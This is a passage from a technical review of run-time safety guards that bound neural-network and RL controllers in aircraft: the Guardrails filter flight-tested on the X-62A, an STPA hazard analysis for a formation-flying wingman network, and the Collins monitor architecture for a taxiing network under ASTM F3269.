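The inner minimum is the smallest margin during the turn. The other term checks that the aircraft has finished the turn by the end of the simulation. If h_I is zero or positive, the aircraft can escape without breaking a limit. The states where this holds form the **implicit safe set**. It is "implicit" because the computer checks whether a state belongs to it by simulating the turn, without a written definition of the set's boundary.

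Suppose an aircraft flies straight at a geofence at 200 m/s, and its backup controller turns with a bank of 60°. The turning radius is:

R = V²/(g tan φ) = 200²/(9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 2,350 m

If the time needed to roll into the bank is ignored, the aircraft comes 2,350 m closer to the fence before flying parallel to it. If it starts the turn 3,000 m away, the smallest margin is about 650 m. At 2,000 m, it is already outside the implicit safe set. The full turn takes about 37 seconds, so T has to be at least that long. In the flight tests, the researchers converted the distance to the fence into a time-to-collision measure.

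Auto GCAS, Black-Box Simplex and Guardrails all simulate an escape to decide whether to intervene, but only Guardrails uses the size of the margin to decide how strongly to intervene.

### Blending two commands

The command that Guardrails sends to the aircraft is a weighted average of the desired command and the backup command:

k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the pilot's command passes almost unchanged. It rises to 1 at the boundary, where only the backup command remains. The positive constant β sets how late the filter acts.

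Suppose a pilot near the altitude ceiling pulls for 4 g, while the backup controller asks for 1.2 g, the load in a level turn with a bank of about 34°. With β = 2 and a margin of h_I = 0.1, λ is exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, and the aircraft receives a command for:

0.18 × 4 + 0.82 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7 g

The table shows the same two requests at other margins.

| Margin h_I | Weight of the backup command λ | Load commanded |
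|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 | 4.0 g |
| 1 | 0.14 | 3.6 g |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 3.0 g |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.7 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 g |

With β = 10, λ at a margin of 0.1 would be only 0.37, and the pilot would still get 3.0 g. The filter would then have to remove the rest of the pilot's control over a much shorter distance.

Blending needs less computation than a quadratic program built on the same h_I because it uses only the value of h_I, while the quadratic program also needs the gradient. The gradient describes how the simulated escape would change if each part of the current state were slightly different. For the eight-variable aircraft model in Guardrails, computing it can mean calculating 64 extra quantities throughout the simulation.

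The drawback is that λ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's command. A quadratic program doesn't change a command that already satisfies the safety condition, but Guardrails dilutes even a helpful command, such as a hard turn away from the fence, until the margin has grown. Its change to the command is therefore not always the smallest that would keep the aircraft safe.

### Why the limits hold in the model

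The aircraft can leave the implicit safe set only by crossing the set's boundary. On the boundary, h_I is 0, so λ is 1 and the aircraft receives exactly the backup command. The backup controller keeps the aircraft in the set from any state in it, including the boundary. The aircraft therefore moves along the boundary or back inside, whatever the pilot or agent requests.

The blended command also stays within the control limits. If the controls allow loads between 0.2 and 4 g, and both the desired and the backup command lie in that range, any weighted average of them does too.

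The proof needs several assumptions:

- The aircraft starts inside the implicit safe set.
- Once the aircraft is in the backup set, the backup controller keeps it there.
- The margin functions and both controllers are locally Lipschitz in the state, which means that a small change in the state changes their output by at most a proportionate amount. The equations of motion then have only one solution from each starting state. If there were several, one might stay in the set while another left it.
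- The aircraft moves as the model predicts, and the filter knows its true state.

The desired command can jump over time, as when a pilot moves the stick suddenly, but the proof requires that a tiny change in the aircraft's state not cause a jump. A neural network with smooth outputs would meet this condition, but an agent that switches abruptly between set manoeuvres might not. The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously, whereas a real computer updates its commands in steps.

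### Flight tests with a human pilot

The researchers connected Guardrails to the X-62A through a Lockheed Martin module called the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS). The commands pass through the following steps:

1. The pilot commands a pitch rate and a roll rate.
2. Software converts the pitch rate into a load factor, measured in g.
3. Guardrails uses the aircraft's state, which it receives from SACS, to blend the load and roll commands with those of the backup controller.
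4. SACS converts the blended load back into a pitch rate, while the roll command needs no conversion.
5. The lower layers of the control system work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

Engineers can therefore add the filter without rewriting the software that moves the control surfaces. But a wrong state from SACS would lead to a wrong margin.

The Test Pilot School tested the Guardrails filter on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, covering 14 test points. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter was not tested with an AI agent on any of these flights, although the aircraft can carry one.

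The permitted load range was 0.2 to 4 g. The researchers enforced it by capping the command instead of blending. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g. The command from Guardrails always stayed within the range, but the measured load briefly exceeded the limits by fractions of a g.

**Altitude limits.** The aircraft started just under 21,000 feet, with a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then through the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. The weight λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. But when the pilot held the aircraft against a limit, it bobbed gently up and down. The filter pushed it back, which increased the margin and let the pilot regain influence, and the pilot then pushed it towards the limit again.

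Singletary and colleagues could have damped this motion by giving the backup controller more weight near the limit or making its manoeuvre more aggressive, but they wanted the pilot to keep enough control there. They also found that the filter began to act relatively far from the floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

**Geofence.** The pilot flew straight at the fence, and after about 25 seconds the filter began to bank the aircraft, turning it parallel to the boundary. For roughly the next 25 seconds, the pilot tried to roll towards the fence, but the weight λ stayed close to 1 and the aircraft held its course. The pilot had hardly more control here than a switching guard would have allowed, though the transition was smoother.

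**Combined limits.** In one test, the pilot approached the fence and the floor together with the nose about 5° down. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60° and commanded 1 to 3 g to keep it above the floor. In another test, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75° beside the fence. A level turn at that bank takes 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. The pilot then turned away, came back at the fence with the nose down and pulled up hard at the floor. The filter let the aircraft climb but capped the load command at 4 g. In a ten-minute test, the pilot tried to break the limits several times, but the aircraft crossed neither the fence nor the floor.

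The researchers count all 14 test points as successes. The aircraft kept to the fence and altitude limits throughout, but to the load limits only approximately.

### Differences between the model and the aircraft

The load overshoots show how a mathematically correct guard can still break a limit. In the model, the load N follows the commanded load u with a simple delay:

Ṅ = (u − N)/τ

The constant τ sets how quickly the load responds. Under this equation, N approaches u without going past it, so capping the command also caps the load. The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way, and its load overshoots the command, so Singletary and colleagues propose setting the cap slightly inside the true limit or using a better model of the response.

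Other simplifications could affect the fence and the altitude limits. The model treats the aircraft as a point that always moves where its nose points, and it does not include wind or predict changes in speed. In the 60° turn example, a steady 20 m/s wind towards the fence would carry the aircraft about 380 m further before it began to move away. That is more than half of the 650 m margin, and an aircraft that started the turn with a calculated margin of 300 m would cross the fence.

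During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails could not protect against this because none of its margins included speed. The researchers suggest that limits on the aircraft's pitch and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could help prevent it.

Singletary and colleagues defend the simple model by arguing that engineers usually design flight controllers with such models. They also cite theory and experiments in which filters based on much simpler models kept drones and legged robots safe. In earlier work on Guardrails, a small drone stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a virtual wall. These results make it plausible that the approach works when the machine follows the model closely. The margin an aircraft needs still depends on the size of its errors, which engineers have to measure in flight.

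### From human pilots to AI agents

The safety argument is the same for a human and a machine, provided the agent meets the continuity condition, but the practical risks may differ. A pilot moves the stick fairly slowly, while an agent can issue a very different command in every control cycle. This could worsen the bobbing near a limit or cause larger overshoots. An agent that learns with the filter on might also come to rely on it and fly against the limits for long periods.

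In the Air Force's April 2026 programme HAVE HOLIDAYS, engineers installed an outside developer's autonomous agent on the X-62A and tested safety software that keeps autonomous systems within limits set by an operator (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*). InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) identifies the software as a product of 3Laws Robotics, the company that Singletary co-founded and runs. Neither account gives results or specifies whether the software had to correct an agent in flight.

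## From hazard analysis to guard rules: a neural network flying in formation

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) derives requirements for a guard, starting from the accidents to be prevented. The guard would limit a neural network flying close to another aircraft in a hypothetical flight test named Have Leash. The study contains no simulations or proofs of its own.

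### The planned test

A human pilot flies the lead aircraft through pre-planned manoeuvres. The neural network flies the wingman, a second aircraft that starts some distance away and has to join the lead in formation. The wingman succeeds if it stays close enough to a set point behind the lead for a minimum time. Engineers would train the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results.

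The guard keeps the wingman a minimum distance from the lead and inside a geofence around the test range. If the network's command is safe, the guard passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the closest safe command. The wingman would be the X-62A or a Learjet with similar safety trips, and the trips and a safety pilot would add two more layers of protection.

The test plan also removes some hazards in advance. The aircraft fly only by day, in clear weather and away from other traffic. In early tests, the lead aircraft can be a computer simulation that sends its position to the real wingman, so a mistake cannot make the two collide.

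### How the analysis works

Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. STPA is used to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as specified, as well as the part failures that older methods focus on.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the aircraft allowed it only when switches detected weight on the wheels. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots expected reverse thrust and increased engine power, which accelerated the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. The guard against a known hazard had helped to cause the accident, although no part had broken.

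The steps below follow one hazard from Have Leash, the loss of safe separation.

1. **Losses.** The analysts list the outcomes they want to prevent. A collision could kill people and destroy an aircraft.
2. **Hazards.** They list the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, the hazard is that an aircraft violates the minimum separation. Reversing it gives a constraint, which is that the aircraft must keep the minimum separation.
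3. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. The network sends pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands to the guard. The guard's output goes to a selector, which passes either this output or the safety pilot's commands to the aircraft. Position reports flow back to the network, the guard and the pilot.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask when it would create a hazard. One answer is that the guard sends no correction when the wingman needs one to keep its distance.
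5. **Causal scenarios.** They ask why this could happen. The lead's position report might be wrong, for example, or the connection to the selector might drop out.
6. **Requirements.** They write a rule against each scenario. The guard must correct any command that would violate safe separation, check whether its inputs are plausible and alert the pilot if they are not.

In the fourth step, analysts consider four forms of unsafe control action. The first three examples in this table come from the study. The study lists no duration error for the guard, so the last example is an illustration.

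| Form | Example for the guard |
|---|---|
| Not given | No correction reaches the selector because the connection has dropped out |
| Given wrongly | The guard steers across the real boundary because someone entered the geofence incorrectly |
| Wrong time or order | The correction arrives late because the calculation took too long |
| Wrong duration | The guard ends an evasive turn before the lead is clear |

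### From a requirement to a formula

A computer cannot test "keep the minimum separation" until someone expresses it in quantities that the aircraft measures. Hobbs and colleagues use the positions of the wingman (W) and the lead (L), measured east, north and up:

φ = √((E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²) − ρ

The square root is the distance between the aircraft, and ρ is the minimum separation. The constraint holds when φ is zero or positive. The study does not set a value for ρ, so this example uses 100 feet. If the wingman is 120 feet east of the lead, 90 feet south and 80 feet below, the distance is 170 feet and φ is 70 feet.

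This formula ignores speed, so a guard that waited for φ to reach zero would act too late. Molnar and colleagues, whose 2024 paper shares two authors with the Have Leash study, subtract an allowance for the closing speed c:

h = φ − c/γ

In the simulations, γ is 0.1 per second, so h ≥ 0 means that the wingman would take at least ten seconds to reach the minimum separation at its present closing speed. With a margin of 70 feet, a closing speed of 5 feet per second gives h = 20, which is acceptable. At 10 feet per second, h is −30, so the guard should have slowed the approach earlier.

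The geofence rule has the same structure. For a straight fence, φ is the distance to the fence minus a buffer, and c is the speed towards it. To enforce both rules, the guard must keep the smaller of the two margins at or above zero.

Molnar and colleagues found that a correct formula can still require an impossible action. Their first filter could change the aircraft's speed and pitch but not its roll, so it could not turn the aircraft. When the simulated aircraft flew towards a fence, the filter slowed it to a stop in mid-air. After they added the turn rate to the formula, the new filter steered the aircraft clear of another aircraft and turned it to fly along the fence.

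They also tested the collision rule with a neural network flying a detailed model of the X-62A. After they tuned the filter so that the aircraft stayed within its other limits, the filter prevented a collision in the one encounter they describe. This shows that the rule can work with a learned controller, but one encounter is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### What the study produced

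The Have Leash study lists five losses, six hazards, six matching constraints and 14 common causes of hazards, such as icing, loss of satellite navigation and a distracted pilot. Of the 86 numbered requirements in the appendix, only 16 concern the guard's output, while 42 concern the messages that the lead sends to the wingman. Much of the work of making this guard safe is therefore ensuring that its information is correct.

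The number of requirements does not measure coverage, because some repeat each other and the tables cover only seven of the 17 signals inside the wingman. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as work in progress and leave the designers to set acceptable rates of misses and false alarms later.

Four other constraints are "soft", and the guard does not enforce them. Under one, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second when it is 100 to 300 feet from the lead. Under another, it should stay level with or below the lead so that the safety pilot can see the other aircraft. Breaking these constraints briefly may be harmless, so the engineers would penalize violations in training and let the safety pilot decide when to intervene.

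### Does the analysis make coverage complete?

Leveson and Thomas call the four forms of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is plausible, since a command is either given or not given, and a given command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof covers only the forms, so people still have to supply the hazards and the situations in which a command would be dangerous.

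The handbook also makes the stronger claim that including software and human operators ensures the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses". Formation flight shows four ways a guard built from such an analysis can still leave a gap.

### Hazards nobody imagined

None of the study's scenarios includes a panel tearing off the lead aircraft and flying back towards the wingman. The panel would also send no position report from which the guard could calculate a distance.

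STPA gives analysts a format for hazards, but they have to think of the hazards themselves, so different teams might produce different lists. Hobbs and colleagues based three of their six hazards on earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together. They took a fourth from the "do no harm" requirement of Auto GCAS and added two new hazards about lost data and unfinished tests.

Defenders of STPA can reply that its hazards are deliberately broad, which is a good reply for unforeseen causes that change something the guard measures. If the wingman gets too close to the lead, the guard responds in the same way whether the cause is a software bug or odd behavior by the network. The study's constraint also covers a loose panel, even if nobody thought of one, because it requires separation from "other aircraft and objects". But a loose panel doesn't change anything the guard measures,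 so the guard would not respond to it.

Leveson and Thomas also report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario that those methods found and many more. In some cases, a real accident had happened that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. These results are a good reason to prefer STPA, although they come from STPA's developers and the method may still miss some scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes the more modest claim that without a systematic method, developers cannot be highly certain that they have found every significant risk.

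Engineers using STPA look for the reasons a controller might give a dangerous command. This is harder with learned controllers because engineers cannot read those reasons from a neural network's parameters. The only reason the Have Leash study gives for a dangerous command from the network is training that ignored the safety constraints.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore add experiments to the analysis. They divide a mission into phases and test the trained network in each one while varying conditions such as sensor noise, control delays and wind. They then use the failures to set operating limits and retrain the network. They tried this on a simulated delivery drone in a forest, and state that the method cannot provide formal guarantees for arbitrary networks.

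### Hazards the aircraft cannot measure

The turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, called jet wash, can make the wingman lose control. The study lists this hazard, but the position reports do not show where the jet wash is.

As a substitute, one of the soft constraints keeps the wingman 50 feet away from the path the lead flew in the past 60 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call this an oversimplification. A crosswind of only 10 feet per second would move the oldest part of the jet wash 600 feet away from the recorded path. The wingman could then avoid the path and still fly into the turbulence.

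The best defence of STPA here is that it exposed the problem before anyone built the guard. In the study, jet wash is explicitly outside the guard's scope and is left to the safety pilot. Analysts using STPA identify what information each controller needs, so they can discover a missing sensor early enough to add one. Relying on the pilot is only a temporary solution if the aircraft is eventually meant to fly uncrewed.

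### Hazards detected too late

Suppose the lead's position reports stop briefly while it turns towards the wingman. When they resume, the aircraft are 170 feet apart and closing at 80 feet per second. If the wingman can reduce the closing speed by at most 20 feet per second every second, the distance it needs is:

80²/(2 × 20) = 160 feet

The aircraft's reference points would end up 10 feet apart. Each aircraft is almost 50 feet long, so they would probably collide. The monitor has correct data again, but the wingman is already outside the safe set.

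STPA does cover late commands, and the study derives several precautions from this. The wingman must tolerate small delays in the lead's reports and follow a contingency plan if it loses track of the lead's position. Before a test starts, the software checks that the wingman is far enough from the lead and the fence. If the guard can't find a safe command, it alerts the pilot, who in this example would have only about two seconds to act.

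A guard that looks further ahead has more time to act. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) propose a monitor that estimates all the positions an aircraft could reach, typically over the next 5 to 20 seconds, and checks them against rules written in temporal logic. This is a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as "always stay inside the fence for the next ten seconds". The calculation is too slow to run in flight, so they propose doing most of it in advance and storing the results in tables.

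This still requires limits on what the other aircraft might do. Baheri and colleagues leave out aircraft that are neither controllable nor predictable. Have Leash similarly assumes that the lead flies a planned manoeuvre with only bounded deviations.

### Rules that conflict

Suppose the wingman is flying between the lead and the fence when the lead turns towards the wingman. Turning away would take the wingman across the fence, and holding its course would bring it too close to the lead. It might still avoid both by slowing down or descending. If it is also at the minimum altitude and cannot slow down in time, no command satisfies every rule.

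A filter can combine the rules into one formula, but if the rules conflict, combining them does not produce an action that satisfies them all. Molnar and colleagues note that the individual rules must be compatible, and that the general conditions for compatibility are still an open problem.

STPA can help find such conflicts before a flight. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) describes an automated check of a table of situations. For each situation, the table records whether giving a command is hazardous and whether withholding it is. If both are, the software reports a conflict. In the example above, it would flag the command to turn away from the lead.

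Engineers can then rank the hazards, for instance by allowing the wingman to cross the fence to avoid a collision. Thomas generally prefers changing the design to remove the conflict. For Have Leash, engineers could plan the lead's route so that the lead never turns towards a wingman near the fence.

The check covers only the situations in the table. Thomas gives the example of train doors that analysts list as "open" or "closed", which leaves out a door that is partly open. Similarly, a table that recorded the wingman's distances to the lead and the fence but not its altitude would miss the case in which the wingman cannot descend.

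Guards can also conflict with each other. If the collision guard commands a turn that exceeds one of the aircraft's other limits, the safety trips disengage both the network and the guard, and the safety pilot takes over during the evasive manoeuvre. The study therefore requires the guard to avoid collisions without exceeding the limits that the trips monitor. The study does not determine how large a buffer this needs.

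## Guarding a neural network that steers an aircraft on the runway

Have Leash was only a plan, but engineers in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme built a guard around a working neural network. They then deliberately trained the network badly to test whether the guard would catch its mistakes. The network's task was taxiing, which means driving an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, and the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

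The network uses a camera image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline. A controller then steers to reduce this error. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) names two unsafe outcomes: leaving the runway or taxiway, and stopping on the runway unnecessarily. A guard that stopped the aircraft at the slightest doubt would keep it from leaving the runway or taxiway, but would also cause unnecessary stops in the path of other aircraft landing or taking off.

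### Why software certification does not fit the network

Developers of airborne software normally follow the DO-178C standard. They have to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else, because an unintended function could act at a dangerous moment. One check is traceability, which links each piece of code to a requirement. Another is structural coverage, in which engineers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code they run. Code that no test has run may indicate a missing requirement or an unintended function.

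Neither check reveals much about a neural network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that a network's layers, weights and lines of code do not represent design choices that anyone could trace to a requirement. The code mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds the results. Processing one runway photograph can execute nearly all of it, so engineers could reach 100% coverage with very few tests even if the network misjudged every photograph taken in the afternoon. That mistake would come from the values of the weights, which coverage does not check.

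### How ASTM F3269 bounds a component nobody can certify

The standards organisation ASTM International offers a different approach in F3269. The Collins team used the first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses the term "complex function" for any component that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or a commercial part whose source code is unavailable. The developer surrounds this component with assured parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a monitor, a switch and one or more fallbacks.

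ASTM sets two boundaries for the system. The fallback activates when the system crosses the inner one, called the trigger threshold, and the guard has failed if the system crosses the outer one. The gap between them gives the fallback time to work, as with the X-62A's safety trips.

The standard also defines coverage precisely, as a set of operating conditions:

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

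Each D_M is the set of conditions in which one monitor reliably detects trouble, and each D_RF is the set in which one fallback keeps the system safe. A condition is covered if at least one monitor and at least one fallback work in it.

Suppose a taxiing aircraft has a satellite monitor that needs a signal, a camera monitor that needs daylight, and a braking fallback that engineers have verified only on dry and wet runways. The guard covers a wet runway in daylight even without a satellite signal. At night without a signal, neither monitor works. On ice, both monitors might work, but the fallback is unverified. ASTM requires designers to restrict the system to covered conditions, so this aircraft could not use the network on ice or at night without a signal.

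Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who describe the drafting of the second edition in *ASTM F3269*, add that the guard needs the same level of assurance as the function it bounds. If a steering error could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet the strictest level. The approach therefore helps only if the guard is easier to verify than the network.

Cofer raises the potential problem that a guard may be as hard to build as the network it checks. For taxiing, a simpler guard is plausible, since it only has to detect whether the aircraft is getting close to the runway's edge, while the network has to follow the centreline. A guard for a network that recognises obstacles would be harder to build, because it would need its own way to find obstacles the network missed, and that may be as difficult as the original task.

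### What regulators accept in 2026

ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active, and JSA, the Japanese distributor, includes it in the contents of the 2026 annual volume. A standard like this becomes a route to certification when a regulator accepts it. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which took effect on 18 November, lists the accepted standards for small airplanes. Its main table goes from F3254 to F3309 without including F3269. But the FAA intends the list for traditional designs and evaluates novel ones separately, so a manufacturer could still propose F3269 for a particular aircraft.

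Standards for the learned component are also unfinished. An industry committee is writing one, ED-324, on the development and assurance of machine learning in aircraft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and lists a supplement on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

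EASA, the European aviation regulator, published a proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

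Cofer expected in 2023 that the first networks to pass certification would be those whose failures have minor effects, or those with a few well-defined numerical inputs. For the second group, engineers might rule out unintended behaviour by testing the inputs densely enough or by using mathematical proofs. A network that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs for this, so a guard remains one of the few practical ways to make a safety argument for a taxiing network.

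### Four monitors, three of which measure position

The Collins guard has three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without using the neural network. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. The table is based on Cofer's description.

| Monitor | What it reads | Dependence on the camera | When the guard uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Velocity from GPS | Indirect, because the computer-vision monitor corrects its position | First choice |
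| Computer vision | Camera images, in which it looks for the edges and pattern of the centreline | Direct | GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Acceleration | Indirect, if its starting position came from computer vision | Both other position monitors are unavailable |
| Network confidence | The network's input | Direct | Deciding whether to resume after an intervention |

The satellite monitor works out position by adding up velocity over time, so small errors accumulate. A constant sideways velocity error of 0.05 m/s becomes a position error of 1.5 m after 30 seconds. The inertial monitor has to add up twice, from acceleration to velocity and from velocity to position. With a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², its position error is:

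½ × 0.01 × 30² = 4.5 m after 30 seconds, and ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 m after a minute

This makes it suitable only for bridging short gaps.

The corrections can also spread an error from one monitor to another, even though the monitors use different sensors. If the computer-vision monitor mistakes the painted line at the runway's edge for the centreline, and the satellite monitor is corrected to match, both will give the same wrong position. The input manager in ASTM's architecture could catch this with a consistency check, since an aircraft can't move 15 m sideways between two camera images. A slow drift in the measured position would be harder to detect.

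The computer-vision monitor uses conventional edge and pattern detection, so it is unlikely to share the network's training faults. But both work from camera images, so glare or a dirty lens could cause errors in both. The guard is best protected against such faults when GPS is working and its last correction was sound.

### Slowing down before stopping

A component called the monitor selector continually chooses the position estimate with the highest confidence. The contingency manager then combines this estimate with data on the runway and the aircraft's braking, and issues one of three commands:

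- **NORMAL** leaves the network in charge of performance.
- **SLOW** reduces the aircraft's speed.
- **HALT** stops the aircraft.

Either the aircraft's current position or its predicted position after braking can trigger a SLOW or HALT command. Cofer's reasons for the intermediate SLOW command are that it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain.

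The following example uses assumed numbers to show how much this can help. An aircraft taxis at 10 m/s and points 5° away from the centreline. It must stay within 10 m of the line, and the position estimate may be wrong by 1 m. The brakes take effect after 0.5 s and slow the aircraft at 2 m/s². The stopping distance is:

10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 2) = 30 m

Over that distance the aircraft drifts 30 × sin 5° ≈ 2.6 m further from the line. The guard therefore must command HALT when the estimated cross-track error reaches 10 − 1 − 2.6 = 6.4 m. At 5 m/s, the aircraft needs only 8.75 m to stop and drifts less than 0.8 m, so HALT can wait until 8.2 m.

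Suppose the aircraft is 5 m from the line. At 10 m/s, it would reach the HALT threshold in 1.6 seconds. If the guard commands SLOW immediately, the aircraft takes three seconds to slow to 5 m/s and is then about 7.1 m from the line. It has another 2.7 seconds before it must stop, so the network has 5.7 seconds in total to correct its estimate and steer back.

Uncertainty about the aircraft's position reduces this margin, so the guard has to stop the aircraft closer to the centreline. If the satellite signal disappears and the inertial monitor's possible error grows to 4 m, the HALT threshold at 10 m/s falls from 6.4 m to 3.4 m.

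The confidence monitor helps the guard determine whether the network can resume after a temporary SLOW or HALT. It does not measure the aircraft's position, but a return to the centreline would be little reason to resume if the network's input images were still unlike any in its training.

### What the proof covers

The network could make any mistake, so the safety argument depends on the monitor selector and contingency manager. The team wrote formal specifications for both, then generated the software and proofs of its correctness from them. This removes the risk that a programmer introduces errors when translating a specification into code.

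Engineers also modelled the whole architecture and checked it with a tool called AGREE, according to Cofer. In such a model, each component has a contract that lists its assumptions about its inputs and its guarantees about its outputs. For example, a contract could guarantee that the contingency manager commands HALT in time for the aircraft to stop on the runway, provided the chosen position estimate is within its stated error. AGREE checks whether the components' contracts together imply the property required of the system. The engineers used another tool, Resolute, to build the assurance case from the architecture.

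*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, gives a machine-checked version of the Simplex safety argument for drones. In this version, the monitor tests the system only at intervals.

In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, one drone follows another and brakes when it gets too close. The proof assumes that both drones' speeds stay within known limits. While working on the proof, they found they also had to add a maximum interval between the monitor's checks.

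The taxiing guard depends on similar assumptions. If the runway is icier than the braking data allow for, the aircraft will travel further than the contingency manager predicts. If the runway database gives the wrong width, the software will protect the wrong boundary. The generated code would still match its specification in both cases.

*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* derives conditions on the network's behaviour under which a simulated or real taxiing system as a whole is safe. A monitor can check these conditions during operation. They also show engineers which network errors matter, whereas the Collins monitors respond to where the aircraft ends up.

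### Tests with deliberately bad networks

The Collins team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. to produce unsafe behaviour. The different light and shadows presumably made the runway look unlike the training images. Cofer presents this case with and without the guard. With the guard, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In another case, a network trained only on afternoon images ran at noon, and the guard commanded SLOW or HALT depending on the predicted cross-track error.

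Cofer reports no number of interventions, unnecessary stops or failures. The two guarded cases show that the architecture can catch errors from poor training, but they are weak evidence of how reliably it does so. A guard that succeeded only 22% of the time would still succeed in two independent runs about one time in twenty. Neither case involved a failed position monitor, weak brakes or an incorrect runway database, which are the faults that could defeat the guard.

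Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing later demonstrated machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. The demonstrations were part of a project with EASA to work out requirements for safety-related AI. They don't provide a success rate for the Collins guard.

Collins and its partners also applied their approach to collision avoidance in the air. In the setup Cofer described in 2023, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft. The guard predicts both aircraft's paths, checks whether they stay far enough apart and selects a plan. The demonstrations included different encounter angles, a moving storm and an intentionally defective network. Cofer again gives no counts. This guard's fallback is more useful than stopping,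 because the backup planner can steer the aircraft around the danger and the flight can continue.

The team also used Marabou, a tool that can prove properties of neural networks, to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Engineers can find such a defect before flight and add a guard against it, but they still have to correct the network.

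### The cost of frequent fallback

DARPA reviewed the programme's achievements when it announced a successor in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (June 2022). It stated that monitoring and recovery keep operations safe, but that frequent use of the fallback compromises the mission. It attributed the frequent interventions to brittle networks that generalise poorly to new situations. The announcement gives no figures, and DARPA had reason to emphasise the old programme's shortcomings because it was making the case for a new one, but the trade-off between safety and completing the mission does follow from how a guard works.

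If a network has a 1% chance of forcing a stop in each minute of taxiing, it completes a ten-minute taxi without stopping about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If the chance is 10% per minute, it does so about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The guard may have worked perfectly in both cases, but the second aircraft would be of little use at a busy airport.

The more often the network makes dangerous errors, the more reliable the guard must also be. If the guard misses one dangerous error in 1,000 and the network makes one every 1,000 hours, an error gets past the guard every million hours on average. If the network makes one every hour, an error gets past every 1,000 hours on average. This is one reason ASTM advises against using runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

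Triggering the guard later would cause fewer interruptions but leave the aircraft less room to stop. A better fallback would help, such as a controller that steers by GPS when the network fails. But if that controller could steer well enough to finish most journeys, there would be less reason to use the network. Combining the two is most valuable when the network is clearly better than the fallback and the fallback is rarely needed.

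HALT also leaves the network's weights unchanged. A network that misjudges afternoon shadows will probably do so again if the aircraft resumes in the same light. Engineers can retrain the network on the images that led to an intervention, but DARPA notes that retraining may not remove a defect or make the network generalise better. Retraining can also introduce new errors. DARPA's successor programme therefore set out to combine neural networks with explicit knowledge and rules, so that the component itself would need its fallback less often.

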